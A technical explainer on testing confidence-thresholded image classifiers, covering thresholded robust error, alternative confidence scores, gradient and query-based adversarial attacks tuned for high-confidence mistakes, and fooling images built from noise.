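Each classifier gets its own τ so that models like A and B can be compared fairly. On SVHN, the rule gave a τ of about 0.6 for the network that Stutz and colleagues trained with their own method. They first tried to interpolate the threshold from the ROC curve, but this distorted the results, especially for acceptance rates near 100%.

The rule is strict because most users are not under attack most of the time, and they lose a correct answer whenever the classifier rejects one. The rule also makes τ depend on very few images. With 1,000 correct labels in the held-out set, only about ten lie below τ. The share of correct answers that the classifier accepts in later use could easily be anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6% by chance. A larger held-out set narrows this range.

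### Thresholded robust error

With τ fixed, the tester attacks a separate set of images and counts the confident mistakes. Ordinary robust error is the share of images that the classifier mislabels under attack, whatever its confidence. Stutz and colleagues adapt it to a classifier that can abstain:

RErr(τ) = Σₙ max(Wₙ, W′ₙ) / Σₙ max(Aₙ, A′ₙ)

Aₙ is 1 if the classifier accepts the clean version of image n, meaning that its confidence is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. Wₙ is 1 if the classifier accepts the clean version and labels it wrongly, and 0 otherwise. A′ₙ and W′ₙ are defined the same way for the attacked version. An image therefore counts as an error if the classifier makes a confident mistake on either version, and it counts in the total if the classifier accepts either version.

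Here is an example with τ at 0.80. It includes more rejected clean images than the 99% rule would allow, to cover the different cases.

| Image | Clean version | Attacked version | Error | In the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 0.99 | Wrong, 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Right, 0.97 | Wrong, 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Right, 0.98 | Right, 0.90 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Right, 0.70 | Wrong, 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
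| 5 | Wrong, 0.60 | Wrong, 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Wrong, 0.85 | Wrong, 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Right, 0.65 | Wrong, 0.72 | No | No |

The thresholded robust error is 4/6, or 67%. The ordinary robust error is 6/7, or 86%, because it also counts images 2 and 7, on which the classifier abstains under attack. If τ is 0, the two measures are equal, so a tester can compare results with those for classifiers that never abstain.

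The denominator includes images whose clean version passes the threshold, because counting only accepted attacked images would ignore the attacks that the classifier rejected. Suppose a classifier accepts 100 clean images and labels them correctly, then rejects 99 of the attacked versions and mislabels the other one with high confidence. Its thresholded robust error is 1%. If the denominator included only accepted attacked images, the error would be 100%.

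The false positive rate on a ROC curve is the share of attacked images that pass. It is more lenient than thresholded robust error because it leaves out images like 5 and 6, which the classifier mislabelled before the attack. Stutz and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 47.6% and a thresholded robust error of 62.7% for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

If the tester runs several attacks, the attacked version in the formula should be the worst one for each image, meaning the one that gets a wrong label with the highest confidence. Suppose one attack succeeds on half the images and a second attack succeeds on the other half. Each alone gives an error of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success image by image. For the SVHN network that Stutz and colleagues had trained by their own method, the strongest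 single attack run gave an error of 23.6%, and the worst case for each image over all the runs gave 39.1%.

The result can also depend on the 99% figure. Stutz and colleagues report that thresholds accepting 98% or 95% of correct clean answers improve the results only slightly, but their numbers include exceptions. For an adversarially trained SVHN network, they measured these thresholded robust errors:

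| Attack | 99% accepted | 98% accepted | 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value may change by up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| Only ten values may change | 73.6% | 57.9% | 38.9% |

Reporting all three settings costs nothing, because the attacked images stay the same.

Thresholded robust error has several limitations. Computing it exactly would require checking every permitted change to every image, so testers estimate it with an attack, and a weak attack makes the estimate too low. The measure counts every abstention under attack as harmless, although Chen and colleagues showed that a classifier can score well and still abstain after tiny changes. It also does not count an attack that lowers the confidence on a correct label to 0.3. A tester should therefore also report how often the classifier abstains on attacked images and its error rate on the clean images that it accepts.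 On CIFAR-10, this clean error rate was 7.4% after ordinary training, 6.7% with the method of Stutz and colleagues, and 15.5% for the adversarially trained network. Unrecognisable images have no correct label, so the corresponding measure for them is the share that the classifier accepts at the same τ.

### Testing a score other than softmax

A classifier can base its abstentions on something other than its top softmax value. Galil and El-Yaniv count any number that ranks images by how likely their labels are to be right as a confidence score, even if it is not a probability. Besides softmax, they examine three methods:

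- A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks.
- Dropout sampling runs one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units, then measures how uncertain the averaged output is.
- SelectiveNet has an extra output that learns when to reject an image, given a coverage that the user wants.

ROC curves, risk-coverage curves and thresholded robust error work with any such score because they need only a ranking and a threshold. The ECE, the KS error and the Brier score need a probability. To use a different score, the tester has to reset τ by the 99% rule and aim the attack at that score. When Stutz and colleagues tested two detection programs, they kept, for each image, the attacked version with the worst detection score, not the one with the highest softmax confidence.

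Another option is to check whether a label survives harmless changes to the image. The 2026 paper on perturbation consistency makes six changed copies of each image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. If S is the fraction of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in confidence, the consistency score is

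C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

If five of six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.12 on average, C is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.88, or about 0.86.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at telling right labels from wrong ones. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, over the 16 combinations of network and image collection, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The paper explains the weaker result with a proof that a change can flip the label only if the gap between the top two logits is small compared with the shift the change causes in the logits. Softmax confidence already reflects that gap. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift barely helped to find the wrong labels, with an area under the curve of 0.515.

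On attacked images, the order was reversed. At a budget of 2/255, the area for separating clean images from attacked ones was 0.829 for consistency and 0.370 for softmax. At 8/255, it was 0.726 for consistency and 0.023 for softmax. But that attack was not designed to affect the consistency score. In a second experiment, on four networks at 4/255, the attack was also designed to keep the new label stable under the six changes. With a moderate weight on stability, 70% of attacks still changed the label, and the area for consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.67. With a heavy weight, the area fell to 0.09, meaning that attacked images were usually more stable than clean ones, but only 6% of attacks changed the label.

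So the attacker could evade the score or change the label, but could seldom do both. The paper includes no tests of stronger attacks of this kind and does not claim robustness. An area of 0.829 also does not show how many attacked images would pass a threshold that accepts 99% of correct clean answers. To find out, a tester would have to set τ on the consistency score and measure the thresholded robust error under an attack that targets that score.

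## Making altered photographs that are misclassified with high confidence

If an attack finds only low-confidence mistakes when high-confidence ones exist within the same perturbation budget, the measured thresholded robust error is too low. The confidence of the mistakes an attack finds depends largely on its objective, the quantity the search maximizes or minimizes.

Carlini and colleagues describe two common objectives. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change δ that gives a wrong label:

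min over δ of ‖δ‖, such that the label of x + δ is wrong

A maximum-loss attack may use the whole budget, and searches for the change that gives the highest loss L on the correct label y:

max over δ of L(x + δ, y), such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) adds a regularised form of attack, which combines distance and loss in one sum. It explains the attacks with linear models because their geometry is simple. A linear model also shows how the objective affects confidence.

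### The smallest change and the full budget

An example classifier sorts 32-by-32 colour pictures into cats and dogs. It multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the products and a constant. The result, z, is the cat logit minus the dog logit, so the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For one photograph of a cat, z is 2.0, so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.88.

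An attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. This reduces z by ε × 0.05 × 3,072, or 153.6ε, and no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget reduces it more. z reaches 0 when ε is 2.0/153.6, or about 0.013 (3.3/255). A slightly larger ε flips the label to "dog", with a confidence barely above 0.50. With the full budget of 8/255, z falls by 4.82 to −2.82, and the confidence in "dog" is 0.94.

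| Change to each colour value | z | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | Cat | 0.88 |
| 2/255 | 0.80 | Cat | 0.69 |
| Just over 3.3/255 | Just below 0 | Dog | 0.50 |
| 6/255 | −1.61 | Dog | 0.83 |
| 8/255 | −2.82 | Dog | 0.94 |

(These figures assume that no value is so close to 0 or 255 that it can't move the full distance.)

Suppose the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 0.8. It abstains on the misclassified image with the smallest change, so a tester who ran only a minimum-distance attack would record a pass. But with any budget above about 5.6/255, an attacker can alter the same photograph so that the classifier mislabels it with confidence above 0.8.

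The minimum-distance result would also be much the same for any other classifier whose confidence varies smoothly, because the search stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is never much above 0.5. The distance to the boundary helps measure robustness, but the confidence there is almost useless for judging how confident the classifier's mistakes can be.

### The fast gradient sign method

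In a deep network, the attacker can't read the right direction for each pixel from a list of weights, but can compute it from the gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L measures how fast the loss on the correct label rises as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so each value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. A final clip keeps the values between 0 and 1.

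On the cat-and-dog classifier, this one step produces the 0.94 image, because each component of the gradient has the opposite sign to the corresponding weight. For any linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with an ε of 0.25 on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

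The method alters each image by the maximum amount allowed, but the resulting confidence still varies with the model. At the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of altered MNIST digits, more than the deeper network did, but its average confidence on them was 79.3%, compared with 97.6% for the deeper network.

A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the original photograph, and that direction may be wrong a short distance away. The weakness is clearest when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) picked target classes at random for Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The one-step method reached the target for 2% of images, even with a search over ε, while a version with many small steps reached it for 99%. Carlini and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method was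 never meant as a strong test, and advise against using it alone.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient after each small step. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start with a random change δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every value of δ by a step of size γ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
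4. Clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε, then clip x + δ to between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until T steps are complete.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

δ ← clip(δ + γ × sign(∇ L(x + δ, y)))

The clipping is the "projection" in the name. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a change that starts at zero reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction. A fifth step would take it to 10/255, and the clip brings it back to 8/255. If the gradient's sign then reverses, the next step reduces the change to 6/255, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

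For an ℓ2 budget, Stutz and colleagues divide the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component. If δ becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

PGD is a maximum-loss attack, so it keeps raising the loss after the classifier's label becomes wrong. Some programs stop at the first wrong label to save time, which makes PGD close to a minimum-distance attack.

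The settings have to suit the images. The *attacks module* in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, defaults to an ε of 0.3, a step size of 0.05 and 10 steps. An ε of 0.3 is usable on MNIST, but Carlini and colleagues warn that noise of only 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The number of steps times the step size should also comfortably exceed ε. Twenty steps of 0.001, starting from the original image, can change a value by at most 0.02, which leaves more than a third of an ε of 8/255 unused.

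### Carlini and Wagner's margin

Carlini and Wagner designed a minimum-distance attack with a setting that pushes the image past the boundary. The attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and c sets the weight of f relative to distance. The ℓ2 version squares the distance. The inner part of f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive until the label becomes t, and then negative. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so increasing the target's lead beyond κ does not reduce f any further.

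Carlini and Wagner usually set κ = 0, so the search stops as soon as the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. This corresponds to the 0.50 row of the table above. To reach a random target on a CIFAR-10 network, their ℓ2 attack needed an average change of 0.33, and their ℓ∞ attack needed 0.013, about the same as in the worked example. A tester who allows the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but keeps these ℓ2 images leaves about a third of the budget unused.

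A larger κ demands a larger lead. If the target's logit beats each of the K − 1 others by at least κ, then

confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−κ))

Rearranging this gives the κ that guarantees a confidence of τ:

κ = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) + ln(K − 1)

To guarantee a confidence of 0.9, κ has to be about 2.2 with two classes, 4.4 with ten and 9.1 with a thousand. These values assume that all the other classes tie for second place, so a smaller κ is enough if one of them is well ahead of the rest. The logits in the formula must be the ones that enter the softmax, after any temperature scaling.

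The attack has no fixed budget, so a higher κ produces a larger change. On the cat-and-dog classifier, a κ of 2.2 requires a change of 7.0/255, and a κ of 3 requires 8.3/255. A tester with a budget of 8/255 would have to search for the highest κ that fits, which is 2.82, and would get the same image as PGD, classified with 0.94 confidence.

Carlini and Wagner raised κ to make images that would also fool a second network. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of images that also fooled the other network rose steadily to nearly 100%. An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights can therefore make images that a similar network misclassifies with high confidence, then submit them to the classifier.

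The method uses logits rather than probabilities in f, a choice that matters for other attacks too. On MNIST with random targets, the attack always succeeded with logits, but only 44% of the time when the same formula used softmax probabilities. Near the original photograph, the target's probability is so close to 0 that small changes to the image barely affect it, whereas the target's logit changes at a nearly constant rate all the way to the adversarial image.

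Rounding can also undo a misclassification. A search treats colour values as continuous, so an image only just past the boundary may cross back when a program rounds its values to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner repair such images by changing one value at a time, and count an image as a success only if it is still misclassified after rounding. A tester should likewise measure confidence on the rounded image.

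### Lowering the correct class or raising a wrong one

Even an attack that uses its whole budget can miss the confident mistakes. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so maximising it means making p as small as possible. The formula doesn't involve how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose that the budget allows two altered versions of a cat photograph, with these probabilities:

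| Version | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

A maximum-loss attack returns version A because its loss is higher. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the classifier abstains on A. The tester therefore records no confident mistake, although the classifier would have labeled version B a dog with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

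To find B, the attack has to maximise the probability of the best wrong class:

max over δ of [ max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ) ], such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attack can try to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label or raise its confidence in another. These objectives are equivalent when there are only two classes, because any probability the correct class loses goes to the other, but they can differ when there are more. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying both kinds of attack, even when the aim is only to change the predicted label.

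The choice matters more for some networks than for others. Stutz and colleagues attacked SVHN networks by maximising the best wrong class. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the error was 56.9% when they counted every wrong label and 54.9% when they counted only those above the confidence threshold, so nearly every flip was also a confident mistake. For a network trained by their own method, the figures were 91.0% and 38.5%. An attack on such a network can easily flip labels but miss most of the mistakes that would pass the threshold.

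### The MaxConfidence attack

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed the MaxConfidence attack along with the success-failure curve. For each wrong class, the attack runs a separate search within the budget, usually with PGD, to make that class's probability as high as possible. It then keeps the image with the highest wrong-class probability. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

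According to CleverHans, the attack achieves the highest possible failure rate at every confidence threshold above 0.5, provided that the underlying search is optimal. If a wrong class has a probability above 0.5, it must be the predicted label, because no other class can match it. A confident mistake at a threshold t above 0.5 therefore exists within the budget exactly when some wrong class can reach t. The image with the highest wrong-class probability is enough to determine this for every such threshold.

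The argument fails for thresholds below 0.5. Suppose the correct label is cat, and one permitted image gives cat 0.50, dog 0.45 and fox 0.05, while another gives cat 0.39, dog 0.40 and fox 0.21. MaxConfidence keeps the first because it gives dog a higher probability, but the classifier still labels that image correctly. At a threshold of 0.4, only the second is a mistake that the classifier accepts. A tester with a threshold this low should keep the most confident image among those the classifier mislabels.

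For linear models, the search can be optimal. With two classes, one gradient-sign step finds the exact answer, as in the worked example. With more classes, a single step is no longer exact, because one change usually can't line up with every class's weights at the same time. But the logarithm of the target's probability is

ln pₜ = zₜ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where every logit z is a linear function of the colour values. The first term is linear and the second, with its minus sign, is concave, which means that it curves downwards everywhere. Their sum is also concave, so it has no lower peaks on which a search could get stuck, and gradient ascent with suitable steps approaches the highest value in the budget. Repeating this for each wrong class and keeping the best result gives the most confident mistake that exists.

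Lowering the correct class's probability has no such guarantee, even for a linear model. The loss −ln p_y is convex, so a search that increases it may end at one corner of the permitted region when another corner has a higher loss. For deep networks, neither objective is concave, so MaxConfidence's results depend on how well its inner searches perform.

### PGD-Conf

Stutz and colleagues replaced the separate searches with a single one called PGD-Conf. At each step, the program finds the wrong class with the highest current probability and changes the image to raise that probability. The leading class may change between steps. When there are many classes, this takes far less computation than MaxConfidence, but the search can stay with an early leader when another class would have reached a higher probability.

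They made three changes to the search itself:

- Momentum. Each move combines the new gradient signs with the previous direction, at weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which smooths out sudden reversals.
- Backtracking. The program tries a move and keeps it only if the wrong-class probability rises. Otherwise it discards the move and divides the step size by 1.1.
- A start from zero. One run begins at the unaltered photograph, in addition to ten runs from random points.

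The program begins with a step size of 0.001, runs for exactly 1,000 steps and returns the best image from the run, which may not be the last one.

They tested how much each change contributed on SVHN, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Each row below shows the result of a single run per image. The percentages are thresholded robust errors, so a higher number means a stronger attack. Running 300 steps without backtracking takes about as much computation as 200 steps with it.

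| Start | Momentum | Backtracking | Steps | Adversarially trained network | Network trained by their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | No | 300 | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Zero | Yes | No | 300 | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| Zero | Yes | Yes | 200 | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| Zero | Yes | Yes | 1,000 | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| Zero | Yes | Yes | 2,000 | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| Random | Yes | Yes | 2,000 | 51.8% | 5.2% |

The right-hand column shows that an attack with the correct objective can still fail if its search is poor. The network trained by their method mislabels about 2.1% of clean images with confidence above the threshold, so the plain attack, with an error of 2.6%, found almost nothing new. Adding backtracking and more steps raised the error to 22.8% with the same objective.

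The starting point made a similar difference for that network and very little for the other. That network was probably affected because its training teaches it to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes as the change approaches ε. Its confidence is then almost flat when the change is close to ε, so a search that starts there has little slope to follow. Ordinary PGD nearly always starts there, because it draws each of 3,072 changes at random between −ε and ε, and the largest is within 0.1% of the limit about 95% of the time. Stutz and colleagues tried to avoid this by also choosing the overall size of the starting change at random, but one such start still did much worse than a start from zero.

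### The Square Attack

All the attacks so far need gradients, and therefore white-box access. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein published in 2019, uses only the classifier's outputs. Its ℓ∞ version is a random search:

1. Add vertical stripes to the photograph, each of which shifts a colour by +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square region at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to either +ε or −ε, at random.
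3. Submit the new image to the classifier and keep the change only if the objective improves.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The original objective is to reduce the gap between the correct class and the best wrong one. To test confidence, Stutz and colleagues replaced this objective with the highest probability given to any wrong class. They ran 5,000 steps and set the share of pixels covered by the first squares to 0.05, which is about 7 by 7 pixels on a 32-by-32 image.

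The attack needs roughly one query per step, so an online service could notice or limit it. It also requires a service that returns probabilities. It is useful to a tester who already has the weights because it doesn't fail when a network's gradients are uninformative.

### AutoAttack and the standard suites

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't weaken a test by tuning it badly. Its standard version contains two forms of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and the Square Attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers.

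AutoAttack was still the usual suite for measuring label flips in 2025 and 2026. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a leaderboard page with results dated 2026, lists AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as its main benchmark and reports success rates of 100% against an undefended network and 29.3% against a defended one from 2023. A leaderboard site is weak evidence of what most researchers do, but this one is consistent with RobustBench's continuing use of the suite.

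AutoAttack is a poor test of confidence unless it is modified. It runs several attacks in sequence and skips an image once one of them has changed its label, even if the confidence in the wrong label is only 0.4. One of the attacks, FAB, is designed to stop near the decision boundary. Another, a version of PGD, maximises a ratio of logit gaps. Doubling all the logits leaves this ratio unchanged, although it can raise a confidence of 0.7 to over 0.8. A high success rate from AutoAttack therefore doesn't show how many of the mistakes would pass a confidence threshold.

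A tester can adapt it by running every attack on every image, changing the objective to the highest wrong-class probability and keeping the most confident mistake. Alternatively, Stutz and colleagues describe a suite that they built for confidence. For ℓ∞ budgets, it consists of these attacks:

| Attack | Needs gradients from the model | Objective | Steps | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | Lower the correct class | 200 | 50 |
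| PGD-Conf | Yes | Raise the best wrong class | 1,000 | 11 |
| Query Limited (estimates gradients from outputs) | No | Raise the best wrong class | 1,000 | 11 |
| Simple | No | Raise the best wrong class | 1,000 | 10 |
| Square | No | Raise the best wrong class | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometry | No | Raise the best wrong class | 1,000 | 1 |
| Random points | No | Raise the best wrong class | None | 5,000 |

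### What to record

Another tester can repeat an attack only if the report gives its settings. Carlini and colleagues ask for all of them, along with how the tester chose them. For a confidence test, the record should include at least:

- the norm and ε, with the scale of the colour values;
- the objective, and how the program chose any target class;
- the number of steps, the step size and any rule for changing it;
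- the number of restarts, which also help to check the attack's strength, and where each began;
- which image the program kept from each run, and whether the tester rounded it before measuring confidence;
- whether the results include clean errors, meaning photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack.

The choice of norm alone can determine whether an attack changes the label. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are both standard for CIFAR-10. On the cat-and-dog classifier, the ℓ2 budget lowers z by at most 1.39, which leaves the label at "cat" with a confidence of 0.65, while the ℓ∞ budget changes the label to "dog" with a confidence of 0.94.

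Published work differs on whether to count photographs that the classifier mislabels before they are altered. Thresholded robust error includes these mistakes, but in their ImageNet tests, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly.

A tester who includes photographs that the classifier misclassifies before they are altered must also give the attack program the true labels. Without them, CleverHans moves each image away from the label the classifier predicted. If the classifier had labeled a cat as a dog, the program would lower the probability of "dog" and might turn a confident mistake into a correct answer.

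## Making unrecognisable images that receive high confidence

An unrecognisable image has no correct label, so the search only has to raise the classifier's confidence in some class, whereas an attack on a photograph has to move the prediction away from the correct label. The classifier fails if it does not abstain on the unrecognisable image.

### Evolving an image for every class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the original experiment in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They tested LeNet, trained on MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They had hoped that the search would produce recognisable pictures.

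Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It keeps one image per class, the one with the highest probability for that class so far, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random and make random changes to a copy.
2. Run the classifier on the copy.
3. For every class in which the copy gets a higher probability than the stored image, store the copy instead.

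They tried two ways of representing an image. The pixel encoding stores one number for each grey pixel, or three for each colour pixel. The search starts from random noise and at first changes about a tenth of the numbers at a time. The resulting images look like television static. The pattern encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The network is built from functions such as sines and bell curves, so a single mutation can alter the whole image, and symmetry and repetition are common. This encoding can also produce recognisable pictures, as people had already shown by breeding them with CPPNs on the website PicBreeder.

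On MNIST, the pixel encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The pattern encoding reached 99.99% in only a few generations. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the pixel encoding had a median confidence of 21.59% over the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. The pattern encoding had a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

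Many of the pattern images contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The patterns often repeat, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence in many images fell slightly. They concluded that the network relies on small and medium-sized features more than on the overall structure of an object.

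Some of the images also worked on other networks. A second ImageNet network, which differed only in its random starting weights, gave the same label to 64.4% of the pattern images, but only 6.1% received at least 99% confidence from both. A search against the averaged outputs of three networks still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Gradient ascent from noise

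A tester who has the model's weights can use gradient ascent instead. Nguyen and colleagues started from the mean ImageNet image plus a little noise and adjusted the pixels until the classifier gave a chosen class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognisable.

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from noise for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks and the adversarially trained ones that Mądry and colleagues had released all assigned every image 100% confidence.

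Galloway and colleagues describe two acceptable outcomes for this test, which are that the confidence stays low or that the search turns the noise into something that resembles the class. In the second case the high confidence may be right, so people have to look at the finished images. A few of the digits from one adversarially trained network, including a 3, a 4 and a 7, were almost readable.

The wording of the question can affect whether people appear to recognise these images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the pattern images and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When its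 experiments controlled for the choice of images and alternative labels, agreement fell to near chance. Someone who guesses "bagel" for an orange blob may not have seen a bagel, so a tester should ask what the image shows and offer "no object" as an answer.

### Retraining with a fooling class

One remedy is to add "fooling image" as an extra class and train the classifier on the fooling images found so far. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with pattern images, and the results differed sharply between the two collections.

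In one MNIST experiment, researchers added 6,000 fooling images to the training set as an extra class and trained a new network. They then searched for images that fooled this network, added 1,000 of them to the extra class, and trained another network, repeating the process for 15 rounds. By the end, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

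For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. The median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that pattern images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained ImageNet network had apparently learned to detect the style of the images. It also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures, which people can recognise. A tester who repeats only the search that produced the training images may therefore overestimate how well retraining protects the network.

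### Why noise can receive high confidence

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even when the image is noise. A network with 1,000 classes could give each one a probability of 0.001, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to do this, because every training image belongs to a class. Training teaches the network to use features that distinguish the classes. If only baseballs have red stitching, for example, the network can learn to treat the stitching as evidence of a baseball even when the rest of the ball is missing.

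Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model estimates the probability of each class given the image. Suppose that a certain noise image would turn up among bird photographs with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and among bicycle photographs with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁴. If the two classes are equally common and there are no others, the probability of "bird" is

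10⁻¹⁰⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰⁴) ≈ 0.9999

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the image came from one of the two classes. A generative model would also estimate how likely the image itself is, and could discount the 0.9999 because the image is so improbable. In 2014, such models could not handle ImageNet. They are also not a sure remedy. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later findings that generative models can assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data.

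### Near-certainty far from the training images

Hein and colleagues proved that for networks built from ReLU units, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region the same units stay active, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

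Now take an image x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The scaled image moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit is a fixed slope times α plus a constant. Suppose that the last region begins at α = 1 and the logits there are

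- cat: 0.4α + 0.5
- dog: 0.2α + 1.5
- fox: 0.1α + 1.0

| α | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | Dog | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Cat | 0.69 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Cat | 0.95 |
| 50 | 20.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | Cat | 0.9999 |

As α increases, the class whose score has the steepest slope eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows without limit. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. At a temperature of 2, confidence reaches 0.95 at an α of about 35 instead of 20.

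The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. If cat and dog both had a slope of 0.4, dog's score would stay 1 above cat's, and the confidence in dog would level off at 0.73. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine two classes having identical weights in a normally trained network.

Some other designs avoid high confidence far from the training images. A radial basis function network gives every class a probability of about 1/K there, because all its logits approach 0. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form also prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

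The theorem does not directly apply to valid images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

They then clipped the values back to the valid range. Depending on the collection, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. With an α of 8.1, clipping turns every value above 0.12, nearly nine-tenths of them, into 1. The high confidence on these images is an experimental finding about particular networks and does not follow from the theorem.

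### Distal adversarial images

A distal adversarial image is random noise with a small adversarial change. Stutz and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Draw every colour value of an image z at random between 0 and 1.
2. Use PGD to find the change δ within an ℓ∞ budget that gives the highest confidence:

   max over δ of [ max over k of pₖ(z + δ) ], such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

3. Accept or reject the result at the usual threshold τ.

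The inner maximum covers every class because there is no correct label to leave out. Stutz and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. A change of 0.03 is too small to draw a visible bird over static, so the finished image is still noise and people hardly need to check it. If the search has no limit on the size of the change, the finished image may no longer be noise.

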